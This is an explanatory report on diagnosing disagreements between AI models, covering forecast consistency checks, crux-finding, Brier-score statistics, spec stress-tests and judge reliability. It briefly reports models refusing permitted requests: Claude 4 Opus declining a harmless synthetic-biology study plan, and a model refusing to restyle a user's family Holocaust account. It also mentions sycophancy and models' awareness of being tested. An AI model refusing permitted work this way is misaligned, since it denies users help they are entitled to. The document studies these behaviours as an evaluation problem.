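A recurring gap doesn't rule out every artifact. If one model always leaves out cases that the CDC publishes in January, it will give lower forecasts at all three thresholds. So some of the linked questions should avoid the suspect wording or use another source, for example by asking how many people will fall ill in November.

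Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, show how to produce linked questions in bulk. For each question in a forecasting benchmark, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write up to three kinds of variant:

- the opposite event, such as the count staying below 2,000
- a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, such as fewer than 1,800 cases, 1,800 to 1,999, and 2,000 or more
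- a chain in which each event implies the next, such as reaching 2,200, 2,000 and 1,800.

An AI judge removed faulty variants. The researchers then checked 150 of the groups that it had approved and found no mistakes.

The same questions test whether a model has a settled position. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 each question, and it searched the web separately each time. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was off by about 22 percentage points. For larger sets of outcomes, it was off by about 47 points. These figures are root mean squares, which give large errors extra weight, so the typical error was probably smaller.

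Errors of that size can create or hide a disagreement. Suppose Model 1 gives a 70% chance that the count reaches 2,000 and a 55% chance that it falls short, while Model 2 gives 40% and 60%. The models are 30 points apart on the first question but only 5 on the second. Until someone works out why Model 1's answers conflict, neither answer can be treated as its view.

Some of the inconsistency comes from chance and the separate searches. When Yuan and colleagues averaged ten runs per question, violations fell by 42% for opposites and sets of outcomes and by 53% for chains. Much of the inconsistency remained, so averaging repeat runs alone won't produce a coherent position.

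### Do the forecasts obey the rules of probability?

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test forecasts against ten rules. Four of them show the range.

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negation | *P*(*A*) + *P*(not *A*) = 1 |
| Consequence | If *A* implies *B*, then *P*(*A*) ≤ *P*(*B*) |
| Conditional | *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*) = *P*(*A* and *B*) |
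| Expected evidence | *P*(*A*) = *P*(*A* given *B*) × *P*(*B*) + *P*(*A* given not *B*) × *P*(not *B*) |

Small violations are normal, since even two answers to the same question vary. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure how much profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against the forecasts, and count a check as failed once the profit reaches a threshold. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite are just inconsistent enough to fail. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to a total 10 points away from 100%, but they allow nearly six times the profit because the measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%.

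The models in that study date from 2024, but newer ones still violate the rules of probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) reports that two of seven frontier models stayed within about 2 percentage points of the total-probability rule on average, while three were persistently inconsistent. The consistency errors varied in size across questions, and in every model large errors tended to come with inaccurate answers. A model's average consistency is therefore a poor guide to its consistency on any one question, and evaluators should run the checks on the specific question where models disagree.

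Measuring consistency can reveal differences between models that scoring their forecasts against outcomes misses. *Dutch Books for Language Models* compared 15 models that forecast share returns from the same price histories. The profit a bettor could make from a model's inconsistencies differed by a factor of about 100 between the most and least consistent models. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in consistency, but only 32 in Brier score.

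A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. In an example from the same paper, someone who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% breaks no rule of probability. Two models can also pass every check and still disagree, which is what an evaluator looking for substantive disagreement hopes to find. The checks should use the same file as the forecasts, because adding information can change the result. When the researchers gave GPT-OSS-120B the company's name and a news headline, its forecasts became much less consistent.

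A failed check doesn't show which answer to correct. Model 1's 70% and 55% could become 70% and 30%, or 45% and 55%, or something in between. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to resolve such conflicts using the reasoning behind each forecast, which improved Brier scores by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without the reasoning. The written reasons evidently contain information about which forecasts to trust, and they are also the obvious place to look for the source of a disagreement.

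### Finding the crux

Reber and colleagues look for cruxes, the sub-questions a disagreement depends on, by comparing runs of one model. One of their forecasting questions was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy. The importance of a rival airline's bankruptcy would be a crux if the runs differed on it, but Frontier's cash position would not be if every run included the assumption that Frontier was short of cash, however much that mattered to the forecast.

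To find cruxes, a model reads two runs and lists the factual questions they answer differently. It repeats this for every pair, including pairs that reach the same conclusion, because two runs can favor the same team for conflicting reasons. Software then groups cruxes that are versions of the same question.

Each of the 15 Metaculus events had 29 or 30 runs, and each run searched the web separately. Each of the 59 basketball games had nine runs, which relied on scouting reports written in advance. There were three reports on each team from different viewpoints, such as a traditional analyst's and a statistician's, and each run read one report per team. The nine runs covered every combination, so no two had identical evidence, and half of the 36 pairs of runs had no report in common. The researchers acknowledge that some cruxes may come from a fact that only one report mentioned.

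The models were also asked to name the cruxes in advance. For the games, the model first read all the scouting reports. Before Iowa State played Kentucky, the model suggested that free throws might be decisive. One of the actual cruxes was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

To compare the two lists, the researchers pooled 25 predicted and 25 actual cruxes, grouped those with the same meaning, and counted the groups that contained both kinds. They then randomly shuffled the "predicted" and "actual" labels and counted again.

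| | Groups with both kinds | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 59 basketball games | 13.4% | 39.2% |
| 15 Metaculus events | 39.9% | 70.9% |

The predicted cruxes matched the actual ones less often than the shuffled labels did in 55 of the games and 13 of the events. The shuffle is a demanding baseline, and a score below it means that the predicted and actual cruxes tend to be about different things, not that the model would have done better by naming topics at random. Suppose a pool holds two predicted cruxes about free throws and two actual ones about turnovers. Neither topic has both a predicted and an actual crux, so the overlap is 0%. Randomly shuffled labels would give each topic one of each two-thirds of the time, so the baseline is 67%.

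The predicted and actual cruxes differed partly in their level of detail. In the basketball games, 91% of the actual cruxes stated a specific value, such as a number of turnovers, compared with 32% of the predicted ones. Asking the model for specific cruxes narrowed the gap to the baseline from 24.7 to 16.4 points, but the lists overlapped no more than before. Cruxes taken from a single run came closer to the baseline, at 18.8% against 25.1%, but still left out many that appeared in other runs.

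The basketball result held in all four model families tested (GPT-5.4-nano, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS). Models were barely better at predicting their own cruxes than another model's. The size of the effect is less certain, partly because it changed depending on which model extracted the cruxes. Also, a single AI model decided which cruxes matched, and its decisions weren't checked against human judgment. The study gives every crux equal weight, so a missed crux counts the same whether it would move the forecast by 1 point or 30.

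Reber and colleagues always compared runs of the same forecasting model, so they did not test their method on two different models. To extend it, an evaluator could pair each run of Model 1 with each run of Model 2, give both runs the same documents, and record each run's position on every crux. If eight of Model 1's nine runs predict that the measles outbreaks will spread and only two of Model 2's do, the crux may explain the gap between the models. If each model's runs split five to four, the crux may explain why each model's forecasts vary from run to run, but it does little to explain why the two models differ.

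### Do models ask for the right information?

A related test scores cruxes by how much their answers move a prediction market. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, gave eight models up to ten of the same news articles about each of 293 questions from Polymarket. For each question, a model had to propose a crux that would resolve within a given 30-day period. If the market's average probability was *p* in the day before the crux resolved and *p*′ in the day after, the score in bits was

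*p*′ log₂(*p*′ / *p*) + (1 − *p*′) log₂[(1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*)]

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to moving a market from 50% to about 57%. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 55%. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random, and the researchers did not correct for testing multiple models. Picking the moment with the largest move in hindsight would have scored 0.129 bits, but nobody could have known all of those moments in advance.

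These scores don't show which cruxes divide the models. A crux can move the market even if all the models expected the same answer, and the price may have moved because of other news. But the benchmark shows that cruxes that look the same can easily differ in substance. Among very similar pairs in which both cruxes named a numerical threshold, 84% used different numbers, and 24% resolved differently.

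One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. The market moved when police arrested two people, so the first crux scored 0.135 bits. Formal charges four days later barely moved the market, so the second scored 0.002 bits. If two models give different probabilities for cruxes like these, they may again be answering different questions. An evaluator should write one version of the crux, with full resolution criteria, and give it to both models.

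### Changing the crux

A difference over a crux explains a split only if the crux affects the forecasts. To test this, an evaluator can ask each model, in separate sessions, how likely the crux is and what it would forecast under each answer. Suppose the crux is whether the CDC will report more than 50 new measles cases a week, on average, in November:

| | Probability of the crux | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Implied forecast |
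|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 80% | 30% | 40% |

The expected-evidence rule gives the implied forecasts. For Model 1, the result is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If the implied forecasts match the models' direct forecasts, the crux accounts for the whole 30-point gap. The models give the same conditional forecasts and differ only in how likely they consider a bad November.

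The evaluator then adds the answer to the shared file as a supposition and asks for new forecasts. Both models should move to about 80% if November is bad and about 30% if it isn't. Other results would point to a different explanation:

- If Model 1 stays at 70% either way, the crux appears in its written reasons but doesn't drive its forecast.
- If Model 1 moves to 90% and Model 2 to 60% when November is bad, they also disagree about how much November matters.
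- If both forecasts move just as far when the evaluator changes a fact that neither model mentioned, the models may be reacting to any new statement in the prompt.

Dai and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test. They told three other models how each crux had resolved and asked them to forecast the original question. With Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average Brier score improved from 0.198 to 0.176. Models can therefore use a resolved crux, but an average improvement doesn't show that any one forecast moved as its reasons implied.

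### What outcomes can settle

As the introduction's example of forecasts of 70% and 40% showed, it usually takes many outcomes to tell which of two forecasters is more accurate. In general, if the forecasts are *p* and *q* and the true probability is *t*, the expected difference between their Brier scores is

(*p* − *q*)(*p* + *q* − 2*t*)

A negative expected difference favours *p*. In the example, where *t* is 0.7, the expected difference is 0.3 × (1.1 − 1.4) = −0.09. On any single question, however, the difference is −0.27 if the event happens and +0.33 if it doesn't. Its standard deviation is 0.275, about three times the size of the expected difference.

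The lead reaches two standard errors when the number of independent questions is

*n* = 16*t*(1 − *t*) / (*p* + *q* − 2*t*)²

In the example this is 37.3, so the evaluator needs 38 questions. With 38 questions, the observed lead has about a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 75 questions.

The distance between the forecasts cancels out of this formula. What matters is how far the true probability lies from the point halfway between them, here 55%:

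| True probability | Expected difference | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.15 | 11 |
| 70% | −0.09 | 38 |
| 60% | −0.03 | 384 |
| 55% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 40% | +0.09 | 43 |

Two models can therefore disagree strongly and still have equal scores if they are equally far from the truth in opposite directions. Linked questions add little to the number of independent questions, since their outcomes depend on each other. If the CDC reports 2,300 measles cases, the questions for all three thresholds in the earlier example resolve yes.

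Cruxes can settle a disagreement faster. In the measles example, the models are 30 points apart on the final count but 60 points apart on November's cases. If Model 1 is right that a bad November has an 80% chance, its expected lead would reach two standard errors after eight independent cruxes with the same gap, compared with 38 of the original questions. The November figures also arrive before the final count.

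## Do splits over value-laden requests show different values or unclear rules?

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave twelve AI models requests in which two values conflict. One request was about whether an internet company that serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge the rural customers less. In a blog post about the study, they report that Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for fairer pricing, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

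No future event will show which answer to a value-laden request was right, so evaluators usually judge answers against a *specification*, a document in which a developer states how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The specification serves as the resolution criteria, and the person or AI model that checks responses against it serves as the resolver.

The substitution isn't exact, because forecasters all work from the same criteria, while each developer writes its own specification. A gap in OpenAI's specification therefore can't by itself explain why GPT-4.1 and a Claude model differ. Specifications also affect chatbots mainly through training, so a model may break a clear rule because the training didn't work.

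### How the stress test worked

Zhang and colleagues built and scored their scenarios in four steps:

1. They took a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs.
2. For each pair, an AI model wrote a user's request that set the two values against each other, plus two more versions that each leaned heavily towards one value. After the researchers removed refusals and incomplete attempts, over 410,000 scenarios remained.
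3. Five Anthropic models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered each request.
4. For each value, Claude 4 Opus described seven ways to respond, from 0 (extremely opposed to the value) to 6 (extremely in favour). An AI judge then matched every response to a point on both scales.

The disagreement on a scenario is the larger of two standard deviations:

*D* = max(SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2)

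Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high if *D* was at least 1.5. Six models scoring 1 and six scoring 4 would just reach that threshold. Eleven models scoring 5 and one scoring 0 would fall short, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so a high *D* usually means that several models differ from the rest.

The models disagreed widely on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 sufficiently distinct scenarios. This rate of about a quarter may not hold for ordinary requests, because the researchers designed every scenario to force a conflict and pushed about two-thirds of them towards an extreme.

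### Do splits reveal faults in the specification?

Zhang and colleagues tested this by checking the five OpenAI models' responses against the Model Spec. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each read the whole document and marked every response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A response passed if at least two judges marked it compliant. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind.

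| | Random scenarios | Scenarios that split the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| All five models passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| Some passed and some failed | 22.8% | 77.0% |
| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the bottom row. If five models respond in very different ways and all fail, perhaps no response could satisfy the rules. For example, under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they also face restrictions on sharing dangerous information. A model that receives a risky request with a possible research use may break one rule by answering and the other by refusing.

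But failures of every kind were more common in the scenarios that split the models. Among scenarios with at least one failure, all five models failed in 4.6% of the random ones and 6.2% of those that split the models, a difference that could be due to chance. Far more often, some models passed and some failed. In those cases the judges thought the Model Spec favoured some responses over others, which suggests uneven training at least as much as contradictory rules.

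The scenarios that all five models passed show where the rules leave room for different responses. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. Zhang and colleagues see this as a lack of detail in the Model Spec, although a developer might leave such choices open on purpose.

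### The judges disagree too

The three judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% of responses as non-compliant or ambiguous and o3 flagged 35.5%, so the difference in strictness alone meant they had to disagree on at least 12.6% of responses. The two disagreed on 32.5%, so they often flagged different responses.

In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in Gen-Z slang, and the model declined. Gemini approved of the refusal because the Model Spec lets a model push back on requests that go against the user's interests. Claude considered it a violation because the Model Spec lets users transform their own material. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to different interpretations rather than oversights.

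The number of apparent faults depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail a response.

Judges can also contradict themselves. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 500 scenarios, a third of them from Zhang and colleagues' collection. The judges applied 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, both one at a time and all together, and gave each verdict five times. Depending on the judge, verdicts differed significantly between the two conditions on 65% to 79% of the rules, and judges were almost always more lenient when given all the rules. For example, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a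 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule on regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given the full set.

Zhang and colleagues' judges read the whole Model Spec at once, so they may have missed violations that a rule-by-rule check would catch. But checking each rule separately creates more chances for false alarms. If a judge has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a good response on each rule, independently of the other rules, it will flag 44% of good responses at least once when it checks all 57 rules.

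### Faulty rules or stable character?

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the models have distinct characters. In the high-disagreement scenarios, Claude models more often expressed "ethical responsibility", OpenAI models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. But the researchers' blog post says models seem to take "arbitrary positions" where principles conflict, which one would not expect from a stable character.

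Splits can show both different values and unclear rules if the rules allow more than one response and a model's values determine which one it gives. The direction of the splits would then matter more than their number. If one model favours fairness over profit in 85 of 100 conflicts that the rules don't settle, and another does so in 30, they probably have different priorities. If both favour fairness in about 50, they may split just as often without either having a consistent preference.

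Four tests would help to separate these explanations:

| Test | Result that would suggest different values | Did Zhang and colleagues report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Each model keeps its position | No |
| Equivalent rewordings | Each model keeps its position | No, because the extra versions changed what the user wanted |
| Different judges | The models' scores remain apart | For compliance, but not for the 0–6 scores |
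| A clarified rule | The models still differ | No |

The last test is more informative when the models still differ under a clear rule, because ambiguity then can't be the whole explanation. If the difference disappears, the models may still have different values, since they could follow the same rule despite them.

Using different judges is particularly important for the 0–6 scores because the scoring prompt named the model that wrote each response, and names such as Claude or Grok could have biased the scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly used Claude models as judges and that their list of values came from Claude's conversations. They also say they cannot conclude that gaps in specifications are the only cause of the differences.

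Some splits have simpler causes. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology, which the researchers attribute to a separate safety filter. When an undecided voter asked which US presidential candidate to support, GPT-4.1 recommended Joe Biden and Grok 4 recommended Kamala Harris. The models may have differed only in whether their training data covered Biden's withdrawal in July 2024.

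Repeat runs would show how much of a split comes from the models' own indecision. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give a formula for people or simulated people who judge whether a policy permits something, and it also works for repeat runs. If *x*ₖ is the share of runs in which model *k* favours fairness, then

4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*) = (4/*n*) Σₖ *x*ₖ(1 − *x*ₖ) + 4*s*²

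where *n* is the number of models, and *x̄* and *s*² are the mean and variance of their shares. The left side is the total conflict, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum on the right is the conflict within models, and 4*s*² is the conflict between them. If one model favours fairness in 80% of runs and another in 20%, the total is 1, made up of 0.64 within the models and 0.36 between them. Even this apparently sharp split is mostly indecision.

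### What happens when someone clarifies the rules?

Researchers have mostly tested clearer rules on judges rather than on the chatbots the rules govern. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues had five open-weight models act as judges, applying 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, all five judges agreed in fewer than half of the scenarios.

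The researchers then rewrote five contested rules. One had required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version forbids responses that "promote or condone" such things. Disagreement, measured by entropy, fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The original wording left unclear whether a recipe breaks the rule by not mentioning torture. But the new rule also requires less, so some of the consistency came from changing what the rule means. The test used one model following twelve styles of legal interpretation, so it doesn't show that different models would agree as closely.

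Berlin and Swanda (2026), of Cisco, did compare different models in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. They replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with much longer documents, one of them over 300 lines. When models labelled real ChatGPT conversations using the short definitions, they disagreed on 2 to 66 per 1,000. With the long ones, the strongest models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. Part of this drop may simply reflect less flagging, because the long definitions excluded many borderline cases, such as fiction with no real target, and models that flag fewer conversations have fewer to disagree about.

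Clearer rules don't always make AI judges agree more, or bring them closer to human experts when they do. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, rewrote the grading instructions that most divided five AI judges and, as a control, an equal number of other instructions. On news summaries, rewriting the contested instructions raised Krippendorff's alpha by 0.069, while the control edits made almost no difference. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither set of edits clearly improved agreement. Even on the summaries, the judges came no closer to the experts' ratings. They may have settled on a shared interpretation that the experts wouldn't accept.

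OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since Zhang and colleagues tested it, and its newer models comply with it more often. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) report compliance of 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on 596 prompts. They wrote a short guide to what compliance means for each prompt and checked the guides against human labels. However, the prompts cover simple everyday situations rather than difficult conflicts between values. Some improvement was also expected because the older models were trained before the latest revisions. So the results don't show whether clearer rules would eliminate the splits that Zhang and colleagues found.

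In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification those documents discussed. A difference in character between Claude and GPT models may thus come partly from different rules in their specifications.

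### When "it depends" is an option

A split over values is weak evidence of different values if neither model has a firm preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how the answer options affect 24 models' apparent preferences. They compared *stated preferences* (a model's answers when asked which of two values matters more) with *revealed preferences* (its choices in specific dilemmas).

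For stated preferences, the researchers asked each model about every pair of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in five different wordings. For revealed preferences, they gave each model 3,000 dilemmas in which it chose between two actions. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action, and the researchers used Elo ratings to rank the values from these wins. They calculated the rank correlation between each model's stated and revealed rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

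| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| "Equal" and "it depends" allowed | Forced choice | Higher, rising from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| "Equal" and "it depends" allowed | "Equal" and "it depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could answer neutrally about abstract values, they did so 48% to 100% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings, which probably removed weak preferences and made the remaining ones match the models' choices better.

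The last row is harder to interpret because few answers may remain. The stated test has 240 ordered pairs and five wordings, or 1,200 answers. If a model is neutral 98% of the time, only 24 of those answers can be used to rank 16 values, and only 60 of its 3,000 dilemmas count. A correlation near zero could mean that the model has no settled ranking or that there isn't enough data to find one.

Mahajan and colleagues used deterministic decoding and argue that their rankings therefore reflect "genuine model propensities". But deterministic decoding can make a near-tie look like a firm preference, as with the benchmark answers discussed earlier.

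The researchers also put each model's own stated ranking in its instructions and told it to follow that order strictly. The models' choices, including those of the Claude models, often matched the ranking less closely as a result. A list of values that a model endorses may be a poor guide to how it resolves a dilemma.

An evaluator can check a split over values by asking both models again with "it depends" as an option. If both choose it, the original split probably arose mostly because the models had to pick a side. If only one does, the models may differ in how willing they are to state a general priority without holding opposite values.

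### Do surveys measure values or formatting?

Many claims about models' values come from questionnaires written for people. Some evidence suggests that models have stable dispositions that such tests could measure. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on Reddit requests for advice, where each option represented a different value, such as security or achievement. Every pair of models chose the ten values at almost the same rates, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. Across five wordings of the prompt, results on the advice questions varied by 2.5% on average, compared with 9.3% for the questionnaire.

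These results don't contradict the splits that Zhang and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues averaged over thousands of questions that they hadn't selected for disagreement, and two models can choose "security" equally often but on different questions. Some options may also have been better advice, which could explain some of the similarity and why the average choices of 47 human participants had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average.

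Answers to political questionnaires also appear stable overall. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), answers to 62 official questions and their paraphrases had correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 when the models were pooled. But some individual models' estimated political positions changed substantially with the wording.

The opposing view is that the format largely determines the answers. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) had 13 small open-weight models take personality tests as five different people. For each question and person, they used 625 equivalent prompts, combining five versions each of the person's description, the instructions, the question and the option symbols. On one standard test, switching between equivalent prompts shifted the answers by an average of half a point to one point on a five-point scale.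 For many questions, these changes explained more of the variation in answers than the person being played did.

That result may not apply to leading chatbots. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the researchers read the answers from the probabilities of the option symbols, a method that Hua and colleagues found can exaggerate sensitivity to prompts. But trivial changes have also affected answers to the World Values Survey. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that models sometimes answered differently depending on whether "God" was capitalized. Combining answers across 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question made the results more stable.

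Some models also give much more repeatable answers than others. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, models predicted how people would answer two survey questions, with ten runs per person. Krippendorff's alpha was at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. The models were predicting other people's answers, so these results show how stable model answers can be but not what the models value.

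Even a perfectly stable questionnaire answer may be a poor guide to behaviour. Huang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.32 between models' questionnaire scores and the values behind their advice. The correlation for people was 0.41, so the mismatch isn't unique to AI. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) proposes profiling a model by the probabilities it assigns to realistic responses to real users' requests. This is closer to everyday use, although it still measures likely words rather than actions.

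The two positions are compatible if models have stable habits specific to a format. For example, two models might consistently rank privacy and security in opposite orders on a questionnaire but give the same advice when a user asks whether to install cameras in a shared house. *STONIC* (2026) therefore recommends checking first that a model's answers are reliable, then that the same item gives similar results in another format, before combining the scores.

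## How can an evaluator test one split question from start to finish?

Suppose two models split on the measles question from the introduction. The table follows the split through four tests, using invented forecasts.

| Test | What the evaluator changes | What stays the same | Model 1 | Model 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | | | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Repeat runs | Averages 16 fresh runs per model | Prompt, criteria, each model's own web search | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
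| Several prompts | Uses 16 wordings, one run each | Criteria, own search, number of runs | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Clarified criteria | Adds rules on which cases count | The 16 wordings, own search | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Shared evidence | Turns off search and gives both models one file | The 16 wordings, clarified criteria | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Repeat runs narrow the gap by 0.11. Some regression to the mean was likely, because the evaluator chose this question for its large gap. Each run also searches the web again, so some of the change may come from different search results.

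Using 16 wordings narrows the gap by another 0.06, which suggests the original wording happened to widen it. The choice of prompt can even reverse a result. Two published studies disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reproduced both findings in one experiment by changing the prompt. Averaging over more prompts would have fixed this, but adding more test items would not.

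The clarified criteria narrow the gap by 0.12. They count only cases that the CDC has published by December 31, and they include cases among foreign visitors. Model 1's forecast falls because it had been including cases published in January, and Model 2's rises because it had been leaving out visitors. The direction of each change is a useful check. If the evaluator had added only the publication-date rule, which excludes cases, a rise in either forecast would have suggested that the model was reacting to something else in the text.

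Shared evidence narrows the gap by 0.06. The evidence file should contain only pages the evaluator saved before the original forecasts, because date filters on later searches are unreliable. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded what four search services returned for open prediction-market questions, then repeated the searches for 60 of the questions after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters, the later results effectively revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service.

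The format of a shared file can also affect the gap. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave older and newer versions of AI judges the same facts about research proposals. Packets of irrelevant facts brought the two versions' scores slightly closer together than the real facts did. As a control, the evaluator can therefore put each model's own search results into a file of the same format and length. Only the narrowing that a shared file produces beyond this control is then due to the evidence.

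### How certain is the remaining gap?

If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, the standard error of the gap between two averages of 16 runs is

√(0.10²/16 + 0.10²/16) = 0.035

The remaining gap of 0.12 is about 3.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.19. If the models gave the same average forecast, a gap this large would occur by chance about seven times in 10,000. A standard deviation of 0.10 would be cautious for most of the models in the cancer-trial test, but much too low for DeepSeek on the trials where its answers jumped between 0 and 1.

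The calculation also assumes 16 independent answers. Four runs of each of four wordings would not be independent, because answers to the same wording share its effect. If wording contributes a variance of 0.006 and chance contributes 0.004, as in the earlier pilot study, the standard error is 0.059 and the same gap is only 2.0 standard errors.

Underestimates like this seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the true standard error here were twice the estimate, the gap would be 1.7 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

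The reduction from each test is less certain than the remaining gap because it is a difference between two gaps, with a standard error of about 0.05. The reductions of 0.06 from new wordings and shared evidence are only 1.2 standard errors each. For a reduction of that size to equal two standard errors, each test would need about 45 runs per model.

The evaluator can check the whole procedure by entering Model 1 twice, as if it were two models. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a test of this kind and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. This threshold is needed because two different models will rarely have exactly the same average. If the evaluator decides that gaps below 0.05 are unimportant, 16 runs are too few to show that two models agree, because even a measured gap of zero would have a margin of error of 0.07.

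### What changes with hundreds of items?

An evaluator who tests 300 items on which the models don't really disagree should still expect about 15 to show a gap of two standard errors or more. Evaluators commonly correct for this in two ways.

The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 300 items, the threshold becomes 0.017%, or about 3.8 standard errors, and the measles question no longer passes. The correction keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, so it suits an evaluator who wants to make a claim about a particular item.

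The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false findings. It uses each item's *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the models had the same average forecast. The evaluator ranks the items from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and finds the last rank *k* where

*p*ₖ ≤ 0.05 × *k* / *m*

where *m* is the number of tests. Every item up to that rank passes. The measles question has a *p*-value of 0.0007, so it passes if at least four of the 300 items have smaller ones.

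*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied this correction to 166 tests and kept 77. About four of those could be false, but the method doesn't show which, so it works better for estimating how often models disagree than for proving that they disagree about measles.

The guarantee also depends on accurate *p*-values. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which compares ways of auditing models, planted known effects in test data. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of these effects than Bonferroni, but a much larger share of its findings were false. If the evaluator selects the items with one set of runs and tests them with fresh runs, *m* is the number of selected items, not the size of the original pool.

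When the evaluator averages over related questions, the standard error also has to account for how they are related. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at a reading test with several questions about each passage, and accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The linked questions about measles thresholds are related in the same way, so the evaluator should treat them as one group.

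### Does the order of the tests matter?

The worked example attributes 0.12 of the gap to unclear criteria and 0.06 to different evidence. Those amounts could change if the evaluator shared the evidence first. Suppose that sharing the file without clarifying the criteria leaves a gap of 0.16:

| | Own searches | Shared file |
|---|---|---|
| **Original criteria** | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| **Clarified criteria** | 0.18 | 0.12 |

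If the evaluator shares the file first, evidence accounts for 0.14 and criteria for 0.04. The total is 0.18 in either order, but which cause appears larger depends on the order. This could happen if the file included the CDC's notes on how it counts cases, because those notes would also clarify the question.

Banks have the same problem when they explain why a forecast of loan losses has changed since last year. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe how analysts replace last year's inputs with this year's one at a time. The amount assigned to each input depends on the order of replacement. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages over every possible order:

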